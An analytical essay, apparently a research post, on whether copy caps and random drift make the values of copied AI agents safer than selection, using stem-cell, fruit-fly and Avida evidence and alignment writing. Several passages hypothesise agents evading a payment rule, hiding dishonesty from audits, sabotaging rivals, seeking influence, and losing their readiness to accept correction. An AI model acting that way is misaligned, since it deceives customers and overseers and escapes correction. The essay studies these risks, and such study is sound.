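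Vermeulen, Morrissey and colleagues (2013), in *Defining stem cell dynamics in models of intestinal tumor initiation*, measured the advantage that three common cancer mutations give a mouse stem cell competing in such a small group. Loss of the gene Apc and activation of the gene Kras both helped the cell displace its neighbours, yet normal cells still replaced many of the mutants. Mutations in the third gene, p53, gave an advantage only under some conditions, notably in an inflamed gut. *Phenotypic heterogeneity in modeling cancer evolution* gives the team's estimates of relative fitness as 1.58 for Apc, 1.56 for Kras and 0.96 for p53, rising to 1.16 under inflammation.

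Snippert and colleagues studied Kras separately. Three days after they activated it in scattered, colour-marked stem cells, 21% of the mutant families had died out, compared with 34% of normal ones. They fitted a model with eight working stem cells, in which a mutant displaced a normal neighbour about 2.6 times as often as the reverse. In this model, a mutant had about a 65% chance of taking over its crypt, four to five times a normal cell's chance. The 2.6 and the 1.56 probably aren't on the same scale, so the ranking of the mutations is more reliable than the exact figures.

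These results fit the Moran formula's predictions for a small cap. A mutation with an advantage as large as Kras's usually takes over even among eight cells, though it fails about a third of the time. A disadvantage as small as p53's has little effect in so small a group, and a change in conditions can turn it into an advantage. Similarly, a refund agent's habit of skipping checks might make little difference in a quiet month but help the agent get copied in a busy one.

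The Kras mutants also got around the cap, because a crypt can split into two without any crypt exceeding its usual number of stem cells. In normal mice about 1% of crypts split in eight weeks, compared with about 30% of mutant crypts. After 16 weeks, Snippert and colleagues found patches of up to eight neighbouring crypts of the same colour. A regulator who capped refund agents at ten per office would have the same problem if companies could open new offices staffed with copies of their most profitable team.

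Apc mutants gain an advantage by secreting substances that block a growth signal and hold back the normal cells around them, according to Sadien, Adler and colleagues (2024) in *Polyclonality overcomes fitness barriers in Apc-driven tumorigenesis*. The Moran process leaves this out because it gives each variant a fixed fitness, regardless of its neighbours. An agent could also gain copies by making its colleagues' work look worse. Sabotage might even help a saboteur more under a tight cap, where it spoils the record of one rival out of nine rather than one out of 999.

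### What small compartments prevent

Some cancer theorists think that splitting a tissue into small groups of stem cells protects it. *Cancer Evolution* gives the chance that a growth mutation has taken over a compartment of N cells by time t as

1 − exp(−Nuρt)

Here u is the mutation rate and ρ is the chance that one mutant takes over. A larger compartment produces more mutants, so a mutant takes over sooner.

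The formula describes one compartment, but a tissue has many. Suppose that 1000 stem cells live either in one pool or in 200 crypts of five. With an advantage as large as the one Snippert and colleagues found for Kras, the Moran process predicts about as many takeovers across the 200 crypts as in the single pool. But a takeover converts only five cells in a crypt, compared with all 1000 in the pool. Dividing the cells into crypts therefore limits how far the mutation spreads without making takeovers rarer, and the limit holds only until crypts start to split.

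The same division makes other mutations more dangerous. *Somatic selection for and against cancer* (Michor, Frank and colleagues, 2003) considers genetic instability, a fault that makes a cell's later mutations more frequent. Unstable cells are at a disadvantage, so selection removes them from a large compartment, but in a small one they can spread by drift. If instability lowered fitness by 10%, an unstable cell's descendants would have a 16% chance of taking over a compartment of five cells and practically no chance in one of 1000. If both kinds of mutation help to start tumours, compartments of intermediate size are safest.

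For refund agents, the closest counterpart to genetic instability is carelessness when an agent rewrites its own memory, and a tight cap would do little to remove it. Michor and colleagues' result suggests that a cap can be too low as well as too high. The best size depends on how often each kind of change arises, which nobody has measured for AI agents.

The gut's second safeguard, which has a closer parallel in software, is the separation of stem cells from working cells. The five or so functional stem cells in a crypt supply about 250 other cells, which do most of the gut's work and leave no lasting descendants. Michor, Nowak and colleagues showed in *Stochastic elimination of cancer cells* that this separation can slow the takeover by mutations that speed cell growth, though it has no effect on neutral ones. A company gets much the same protection by restoring its agents from a master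 copy.

Like a capped fleet, a crypt has a fixed number of places, and each cell has one parent. But mutations in crypts are mostly accidental, whereas a company's training and memory updates can push its AIs' values in a consistent direction. The company can also store a copy of the original model and inspect its AIs before choosing which to copy, and neither has an equivalent in a mouse's crypts.

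### Fruit flies in captivity

In conservation breeding, people oversee a population and try to keep it as it was. They work under a tight cap because zoos have few spaces. Woodworth, Montgomery and colleagues (2002), in *Rapid genetic deterioration in captive populations*, tested how population size affects the result. They kept 23 populations of fruit flies in comfortable laboratory conditions for 50 generations. Eight populations had an effective size of 25, six of 50, four of 100, three of 250 and two of 500.

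By the end, the small populations had become worse at reproducing in the laboratory, while some of the large ones had improved. When the researchers moved all the flies to conditions that imitated the wild, every population did 64% to 86% worse than the controls. The largest and smallest populations did worst, and those of intermediate size did somewhat better.

The large populations had adapted to captivity. In *Genetic adaptation to captivity in species conservation programs* (2007), a review of such experiments, Frankham attributes this mainly to gene variants that are rare and harmful in the wild but useful in captivity. In screwworm flies, for example, a variant that impairs flight became more common in captivity. Wild rats became more docile over 25 captive generations and produced almost three times as many litters. A company that chooses which agents to copy by how quickly they close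 cases also selects for traits that suit a particular environment. A large fleet would adapt to that measure more thoroughly than a small one, which could include closing cases without solving the customer's problem.

A smaller population slows this adaptation less than one might expect. Frankham predicts its extent with a version of the breeder's equation:

adaptation after t generations = Sh² × (1 + q + q² + … + q^(t−1)), where q = 1 − 1/(2Nₑ)

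S is how far the breeding animals exceed the population's average, h² is the fraction of that difference their offspring inherit, and Nₑ is the effective population size. The terms shrink because drift removes the variation that selection needs. Over 50 generations the sum is 49 for an effective size of 500 and 32 for a size of 25, so the smallest fly populations should have adapted about two-thirds as much as the largest. Genetic markers support this. Frankham reports that even in populations of 25, diversity fell faster than drift could explain. Montgomery, Woodworth and colleagues found signs of selection at all eight markers they examined (*Widespread selective sweeps affecting microsatellites in Drosophila populations adapting to captivity*, 2010).

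The damage in the small populations doesn't readily carry over to AI agents. Woodworth and colleagues attribute it to inbreeding depression. A fly has two copies of most genes, and many harmful variants do little unless both copies carry them, which happens more often when relatives mate. New mutations seem to have played little part. According to senecio7's reading notes on the paper (2009, in *mutation accumulation*), earlier tests on these populations found no detectable effect of new mutations after 45–50 generations. Ten copies of one refund agent have no paired genes and start with no hidden variants, so a small fleet would deteriorate only through new changes.

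Frankham also reviews remedies available to managers, several of which would work differently for software. One is to keep several small populations apart and interbreed them later. Researchers compared one population of 100 with two of 50 and four of 25, all kept for 50 generations. After the small populations had interbred for eight to ten generations, their descendants did better in wild-like conditions than the single large population, and the advantage was usually greater when there had been more, smaller groups. Each small group had lost different genes by chance, and sexual reproduction recombined the genes that survived.

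Pooling four teams of refund agents would give a mixture of four kinds of agent, each with its own team's faults. An operator could come closer to the flies' result by comparing the teams and restoring the values most of them still share. That would fail if a mutation bias had moved all the teams in the same direction.

Managers can also give every family the same number of surviving offspring. In flies, this halved the rate of adaptation to captivity, from 0.7% to 0.35% per generation. Adaptation continued because siblings still differ and compete, and slowing it did not significantly improve how the flies did when moved to wild-like conditions. Agents have one parent each, so a company that replaced every agent with exactly one copy of that agent would remove both selection and drift, leaving only the changes between parents and copies.

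Frankham rates reducing the number of generations in captivity as the best remedy. Hatchery steelhead trout with one generation in captivity reproduced as well in the wild as wild fish, while those with several generations in captivity had only 6% to 45% of the wild fish's reproductive success, depending on the year and the stock. Botanists can avoid captive generations almost entirely by storing seeds, and the Millennium Seed Bank project held seeds of over 14,000 plant species by early 2006. Freezing works for only a small minority of animal species, but every AI agent can be archived, so keeping the original is a much more practical safeguard for a software company than for a zoo.

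Without an archive, recovery depends on the variation left in the population. The flies from the populations of 500 had 14% of wild flies' fitness when they left the laboratory, but regained 70% after 12 generations in wild-like conditions. If all ten agents in a population carry the same change, there are no old variants left for selection to bring back.

### Programs that copy themselves

The digital organisms of Avida, a software system for evolution experiments, resemble AI agents more closely than flies do. Each is a small program written in a language of 26 instructions. To reproduce, it sets aside memory, copies its instructions there one at a time, and splits off the result. Researchers set the rate of copying errors. When the population is full, the new program overwrites another one picked at random, which may be its own parent. Programs that copy themselves faster leave more offspring,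 but speed doesn't protect them from being overwritten, so Avida comes close to a Moran process.

LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, started with a program of 15 instructions and ran populations of 10, 100, 1000 and 10,000 for 250,000 generations, 100 times at each size. A program received extra processor time, and so copied itself faster, if it could perform any of nine logical operations. The populations of 10 that survived evolved the ability to perform a median of four operations, compared with one for populations of 1000 and 10,000 and none for populations of 100.

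The small populations evolved new functions by first becoming less fit. A program needs room for new functions, but an extra instruction usually does harm. In short programs, about 80% of such insertions were lethal, and the rest typically reduced fitness by 10% to 90%. In the Moran process, an insertion that reduces fitness by 20% has a 3% chance of taking over a population of ten, but a chance of about one in 20 billion in a population of 100. Programs in the smallest populations therefore grew longer by chance, and later mutations turned some of the extra instructions into useful ones, a process that resembles crossing a fitness valley. The largest populations also grew longer programs, but they avoided the valley by finding rare insertions that helped at once.

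Drift also killed many of the small populations. Of the 100 populations of ten programs, 47 died out, compared with one of the 100 populations of 20 and none of those with 30 or more. Longer programs had more copying errors, and eventually some populations produced only offspring that couldn't reproduce. The median of four operations excludes the 47 populations that died out. When LaBar and Adami held the number of errors per program constant, no population of ten died out. The median for that size fell to two operations, which was still higher than at any other size.

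The small populations' advantage depended on the balance of insertions and deletions, which were equally common in the main experiment. When LaBar and Adami made deletions nine times as common as insertions, only one population of ten died out, but the small populations lost their advantage, and only the largest still evolved a median of more than zero operations. Similarly, a tight cap on refund agents might have quite different effects if their memory system mostly adds notes than if it mostly trims them.

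Bacteria provide some evidence that small populations can outperform large ones outside a computer. Rozen, Habets and colleagues (2008), in *Heterogeneous Adaptive Trajectories of Small Populations on Complex Fitness Landscapes*, grew small and large populations on either a simple or a complex mix of nutrients. Small populations were at a disadvantage on the simple mix. On the complex mix, they adapted in more varied ways, and some reached higher fitness than the large populations, in which the mutation with the biggest immediate benefit nearly always spread. A tight cap therefore might not keep agents from becoming better at something undesirable.

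### Drift robustness

Populations that stay small for a long time can also evolve programs that lose less fitness to drift, which LaBar and Adami call *drift robustness*. In *Evolution of drift robustness in small populations* (2017), they let 100 populations of 100 programs and 100 populations of 10,000 evolve for 100,000 generations. They then took the most common program from each and put copies of it into new populations of 50. After 1000 more generations, programs from the small populations had lost a median of 1% of their fitness, compared with 6% for those from the large populations.

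The difference came from what a single mutation could do to each program. About 31% of the possible mutations to a typical large-population program were slightly harmful, reducing fitness by less than 5%. For a small-population program the figure was 11%, and more of its possible mutations either had no effect or did serious damage. Among harmful mutations, drift most easily spreads the slightly harmful ones, so the small-population programs were less likely to lose fitness through drift. But they started with somewhat lower fitness, 1.85 against 2.05 on the researchers' scale.

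Programs did not have to compete on robustness for it to evolve. Because of the drift barrier, a small population can't keep many small improvements, so the designs that last are those whose important parts each make a large difference. LaBar and Adami checked this explanation by preventing harmful mutations during the first stage. Small populations then built up small improvements as well, and their programs lost 5% in the later test instead of 1%.

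They also worked out how small a population has to be before it favours the robust design. If the fragile design is fitter by ε and takes n small steps to reach, the changeover comes at about

N = 1 + (n − 1) × ln(1/κ)/(2ε)

Here κ is the rate of beneficial mutations divided by their average benefit. The formula is for Wright's model, and in the Moran process the 2 disappears. With κ at 0.01 and a 1% difference in fitness, the changeover is at about 460 agents for two steps and about 4,100 for ten. A cap of ten is far below both figures, although ten agents could still end up on the fragile design's lower slopes if the robust design were much less fit.

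Refund agents' honesty would be fragile if it consisted of a hundred small habits, as in the drift-barrier example. It might be robust if it rested on one rule whose loss was obvious, for example because the payment system rejects any refund whose stated reason doesn't match the case record. The programs in Avida had 100,000 generations to arrive at robust designs, which would take more than 11 years at one generation an hour, but developers can build the rule in from the start.

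Robustness protects whatever the copying rule favours, though, including a single profitable trick for misleading customers. Avida's programs also changed through random errors in their instructions, whereas an agent that learns from its own work could learn to evade the payment rule. Its successors would then inherit the method with its memory.

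## Arguments over whether random value change is safer

The case for preferring drift to selection starts with harmful changes that selection would spread. For example, if a refund agent works faster by evading the payment rule, a company that rewards speed will tend to copy it. Selection would then also spread each improvement to the trick. Under drift, a trick that works is no more likely to spread than one that fails.

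### Selection for influence

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a well-known account of the danger in *What failure looks like* (2019). Some patterns of behaviour expand their own influence, as with organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once such a pattern exists, it tends to gain influence unless competition or deliberate suppression holds it back. Machine learning tries huge numbers of ways of behaving and keeps those that score well. A system that wanted influence would score well, because performing well is a good way to get it.

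Christiano doesn't claim to know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. They might be common, because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence and few would match the intended goal. But training modifies successful systems gradually, so it might reach roughly the right behaviour while systems are still too simple to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano thinks this behaviour might not last, because in a sophisticated system with an imperfect grasp of its goal, a little more influence-seeking could raise the score as much as a slightly better grasp would.

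Rewarding good conduct may not help either. If operators give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks influence.

A small cap would weaken this process wherever it works by small steps, because the drift barrier limits harmful skills as well as useful ones. Suppose that deceiving auditors takes ten separate habits. Each habit makes the company 5% more likely to copy an agent that has it, and is ten times as easy to lose as to gain. If heritable changes are rare, the Sella–Hirsh formula predicts that, in the long run, a population of 1000 agents would have all ten habits nearly all the time. A population of ten agents would have all of them about two billionths of the time, or 0.7% of the time if the habits were as easy to gain as to lose.

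This protection disappears if the whole strategy appears at once, for example if a language model rewriting an agent's instructions writes a complete plan for misleading auditors. Drift can also produce complexity, since the smallest populations in the main Avida experiment evolved the most functions. The biggest gap is that a copy cap applies only to running agents. Christiano's argument is largely about the candidates that training searches through, and the cap doesn't change that search.

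### Fragile values

Drift favors neither deception nor honesty. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by a goal system that has inherited human morality in detail. A mind with every human value except boredom might replay a single perfect experience forever. A mind that valued the feelings of discovery and friendship, but not actual discovery and friendship, would end up with only the feelings. Yudkowsky thinks that several different losses of this kind would each be fatal, though he doesn't think every one would be.

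Yudkowsky calls the result of letting go of human values "moral noise". People who change their values for the better are guided by some standard they already hold, which random change lacks. The argument applies directly to drift, although Yudkowsky was not writing about population genetics.

Design or selection can reach a narrow target. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aeroplanes are common because designers aimed at flight. Very few genomes code for working wings, but natural selection still produced them. Drift alone involves neither design nor selection. The refund agents start inside the target, so what matters is how fast random change moves them out of it and how much harm that change does.

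Suppose an agent's values can vary along 100 independent dimensions, and each takeover moves the whole group one unit in a random direction. After 25 takeovers, the group will typically be five units from the intended values, because random steps partly cancel and the distance grows with the square root of the number of steps. If selection had pushed every change in the same direction, the distance would be 25 units. The table gives the harm as a multiple of the harm from one change.

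| How harm grows with distance | After 25 random changes | After 25 changes in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to distance | 5 | 25 |
| With the square of distance | 25 | 625 |
| None within four units, total loss beyond | Total, from about the 17th change | Total, from the 5th change |

Random change is much safer in the first two rows, but in the third it only delays the problem. At one takeover every 42 days, the 17th change would come after nearly two years and the 5th after seven months.

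The random changes would have moved the group only about half a unit along any particular dimension, such as willingness to deceive. But the group would have moved nearly three times as far along the dimension that changed most, and if Yudkowsky is right, that could be one whose loss is fatal. A mutation bias would make the problem worse. If each change also moved the group a fifth of a unit in one fixed direction, the movement from this bias would equal the random movement after 25 changes and exceed it from then on.

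### How quickly outcomes get worse

Much of the dispute over fragility is about which row of that table is closest to the truth. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* uses a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. If five independent factors each take a random value between 0 and 1, the factors average 0.5 but their product averages only about 0.03. One factor near zero makes the product near zero, however high the others are. If value were instead the average of the five, reducing one factor to zero would lower it by at most a fifth of its maximum.

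Forethought, though, compares futures with the best that humanity could achieve, so a world of a hundred billion free and happy people might still count as losing most of the possible value. Losing most of the possible value in this sense is very different from Yudkowsky's "almost nothing", and even more different from what a refund company would call a disaster.

The harm also depends on how hard agents pursue the values they end up with. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rail junction with two switches. People value three of the four settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. The agent agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. One type of agent in the paper's model weights each setting by e^(k × value), where k is its optimising power. If all four settings start out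 equally likely and the agent's values stay the same, the chance of a crash is 25% when k is 0, 31% when k is 1, 70% when k is 10 and 99% when k is 50.

A copy cap weakens selection among agents but does not reduce k. Agents could acquire their values by chance and then pursue them very skillfully.

Cross and colleagues also prove that in a continuous world, any test that tolerates even a small error will let through some catastrophic set of values. Their example adds a thin spike of value at the worst possible state, and they acknowledge that it isn't very natural. The proof shows that such values exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Estimating that likelihood requires knowing the distribution that an agent's values come from. Where chance decides which variants spread, this is roughly the distribution of mutations. An operator could sample it by having many copies of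 one agent update themselves and examining the results.

Another theoretical result favours drift. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies an agent whose goal omits something people value. Because resources are limited, an agent that optimises fully and settles on a final state will drive whatever the goal omits to its lowest possible level. A company that chooses which agents to copy based only on the cases they close is optimising a similarly incomplete goal. Drift has no goal, so it is as likely to raise an omitted value as to lower it, unless mutation is biased.

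The harm from fully optimising an incomplete goal can be limited. In an example from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, people care about happiness plus beauty, but the agent maximises only happiness. Beauty can't fall below zero, so the total ends at about 4.25, out of a possible 6.6. This leaves people worse off if they started with three units of each, but slightly better off if they started with two.

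The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a more general reply to the fragility argument in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*. He accepts that slightly wrong values are ruinous in an AI that cares about long-run outcomes and optimises for them extremely hard, but he sees no need to build such a system. An AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to go rogue can be strange in other respects and still be safe. Similarly, image classifiers misread doctored pictures in ways no human would, but they can still be reliable enough for real use. He still calls it extremely dangerous to depend on strange motives to stop AIs smarter than humans from seeking power.

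If safety depends on a few dispositions, most random changes will not affect it. Suppose one neutral change in 20 affects an agent's readiness to accept correction. If a neutral change spreads to all ten agents in a population every 42 days, it would take a little over two years on average for one that affects this readiness to do so. But the readiness is heritable, and if the company doesn't favor it when choosing which agents to copy, it could eventually be lost by chance.

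Whether a change removes a value or adds one also matters. *On the fragility of values* argues that a system maximising the sum of the right values and some unrelated ones could still run a good world if the right ones take few resources to satisfy. On this view, values are fragile mainly when someone tries to define them. A commenter there adds that something can be plentiful without anyone trying to produce it, as carbon dioxide is today.

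For refund agents with narrow powers and managers who can correct them, the first two rows seem the better guide, and random change is probably less dangerous. The third row is much harder to rule out for agents that could act on their values at large scale without correction.

### Hanson on cultural drift

The economist Robin Hanson argues in *Our Big Oops* that human culture already suffers from too little selection. In his account, cultures keep workable norms when they are numerous and varied, and when bad ones die out quickly compared with how fast norms and surroundings change. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures. They changed slowly and often faced war, famine and pandemics, and neighbours soon replaced any that went wrong. Since then they have merged into a few hundred national cultures and finally into one dominant elite culture. Because of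 peace and wealth, cultures now hardly ever die, while activists push for changes that have little to do with whether a culture will survive.

Hanson exempts technology and business practices, which individuals and firms can vary on their own. He worries about norms that nobody can easily change alone. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, an outline of a talk from 2024, traces his reasoning to biology, where he holds that evolution between species matters more than evolution within them. On this view, the relevant population is made up of cultures, and there are very few of them even though billions of people belong to them.

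Hanson considers falling fertility the most plausible example. If it continues, the world's population and economy will shrink, and insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim will come to dominate within a few centuries. These groups have been doubling every 20 years, a rate at which a group grows about a thousandfold in 200 years.

Some readers object that much of this change has a direction and so isn't drift. They would call it selection at two levels, in which behaviour that spreads inside a culture harms the culture as a whole. Others see evolutionary mismatch, in which traits suited to an older environment don't suit the new one. Hanson partly concedes the point about direction, since the essay includes "predictable drifts" back towards human nature as well as random ones. A population geneticist would compare the predictable kind to mutation bias. The diagnosis affects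 the remedy, because if harmful norms win by spreading well inside a culture, more competition at that level would make matters worse.

Hanson worries about a loss of fitness, which is different from losing the values one wants to keep. Hanson's list of predictable changes includes more leisure, travel and democracy and less war, which many people would count as gains. *Considerations on Cultural Drift* quotes a passage in which Hanson describes being moved to tears by the culture's songs, stories and festivals while seeing it as broken. Hanson argues that fitness matters anyway because maladaptive lineages disappear and then can't achieve anything.

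That reason is weaker for the refund company, which fills every vacancy and can keep an archive. Its agents can lose their intended values without becoming less fit, and may even become fitter. Hanson's argument therefore supports stronger selection of AI agents only where selection favours the intended values. Hanson also expects human-level AI to add to cultural selection only if it is free to evolve its own cultures independently of human ones. Müller and colleagues want to prevent a similar freedom.

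### Overseeing the two kinds of change

Selection is easier to forecast than drift. An operator that knows which traits its copying process favors can guess which way values will move and test for that fault. Under drift, the operator can predict how widely values will spread across many groups but not which way any one group will move, so it has to test for every kind of fault.

Selection may also produce changes that are harder to notice, because checks on agents are a form of selection. Suppose 99 of every 100 dishonest variants are obvious and one is well hidden, and each audit catches 90% of the obvious ones and 10% of the hidden ones. Hidden variants make up 8% of the surviving dishonest variants after one audit, 45% after two and 88% after three. Selection this strong works in small populations as well as large ones. Christiano adds that suppressing influence-seekers requires knowing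 more than they do, and that influence-seekers able to out-think their overseers might corrupt the checks. A neutral change that has spread by luck is not especially likely to be well hidden, but in a group of ten it usually leaves no unchanged agent for comparison.

Once managers find a problem, a random change is easier to undo for good than one that selection favoured. If they restore the archived agent, the next random change will probably be unrelated to the last, whereas a change that selection favoured is likely to come back unless they also alter what the company rewards. Yudkowsky warns that lost values may never return, because nothing will be left that wants them back. That could be true inside a group of ten agents that have all changed, but the managers still have their own values and can act on them as long as they control the agents. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell likewise find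 that, in theory, letting people periodically revise an incomplete goal can make optimisation beneficial.

Random drift and selection also differ in how many agents end up with the same fault. For example, 100 companies might have ten agents each. If the agents drift independently, each company might have a 10% chance of its agents developing a particular fault. If all 100 companies instead reward the same behaviour, there might be a 10% chance that this produces the fault everywhere. On average, ten companies have the fault in both cases. But independent drift will almost certainly produce it in some companies and practically never in more than 30, while common selection will produce it in either none of them or all 100.

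Christiano's worst case is a correlated failure of automated systems during a war, cyberattack or other crisis, from which people can't recover. He also worries that there may be no medium-sized failures to warn people beforehand. Ten faulty companies out of 100 would be such a warning, but people could lose it if all the companies used the same model and its updates had the same mutation bias.

A cap could help oversight even if it had no effect on drift. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano agrees that people are more likely to understand AI systems if there are fewer systems and more human labour goes into each deployment.

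### Many separately capped groups

Selection could still act across an industry if a regulator capped each company at ten agents, because drift removes variation within companies but creates it between them. Suppose half the agents in each of 100 companies carry a neutral variant. The companies all look alike at first, but eventually about 50 will have only the variant and about 50 will have none of it. Customers and investors can then choose between companies that differ greatly.

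Suppose a failing company occasionally replaces its whole fleet with copies of a more successful company's fleet. If replacements are rare enough that each fleet becomes uniform between them, the 100 fleets behave like 100 individuals in a Moran process. To spread through the industry, a variant has to take over its own fleet and then the other fleets. The table compares its chance of doing both with a neutral variant's, given a 5% advantage or the corresponding disadvantage at each level.

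| Effect on copying of single agents | Effect on copying of whole fleets | Chance relative to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage | Advantage | 5.9 |
| Disadvantage | Advantage | 3.8 |
| Advantage | Disadvantage | 0.05 |
| Disadvantage | Disadvantage | 0.03 |

The outcome depends mostly on how a variant affects whole fleets, because there are 100 fleets and only ten agents in each. Capping each company weakens selection compared with a single population of 1000 agents, where a variant with a 5% advantage is 48 times as likely to take over as a neutral one. But it also shifts most of the remaining selection from managers choosing between agents to whatever makes one company copy another.

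Honest fleets will tend to spread if customers leave companies whose agents mislead them, even if managers inside each company slightly prefer less honest agents. But if misleading customers is profitable, dishonest fleets will spread despite well-meaning managers. In either case, with each fleet lasting about a year, a variant would typically take decades to spread through all 100 fleets.

Hanson considers a similar arrangement for human societies, dividing the world into many small, insular groups so that selection can act on more groups, but he expects it to be hard to enforce and to greatly reduce innovation. An AI regulator that instead wanted to keep selection weak would have to limit both the number of agents in each company and the copying of agents between companies.

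### Removing a cap later

No published work seems to cover what happens to agents' values when a cap is removed, but the Moran formula gives some idea. Suppose one of the ten refund agents has a habit that makes the company 1% more likely to copy it. Under the cap, the habit is practically neutral, with a 10.5% chance of taking over. If the company may now run 1000 agents and makes 100 copies of each of the ten, 100 agents start with the habit. In a population that large, a 1% advantage matters, and the habit's chance of taking over rises to 63%. For a habit with a 5% advantage, the chance rises from 12% to 99%.

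Removing caps from many groups at once would give selection even more variation to act on. If 100 fleets had drifted apart until the rates at which they were copied had a standard deviation of 5%, the fastest-copied fleet would typically be about 12% above the average. If the fleets were merged, selection could favor that fleet immediately, before any new mutations arose. The fleets would vary more the longer they had been apart.

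A larger population can also recover the intended values sooner if selection favours them. Suppose that every agent has become dishonest by chance, that the company is 5% more likely to copy honest agents, and that one copy in 10,000 changes back to being honest. If each agent is replaced hourly, an honest variant that goes on to take over would arise after about 11 months on average in a group of ten, and after about nine days in a group of 1000.

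The outcome therefore depends heavily on which agents the company copies when it expands. If it built the 990 new agents from the archived original instead of its current ten, the habit with the 1% advantage would start with one copy instead of 100, and its chance of taking over would be about 1%.
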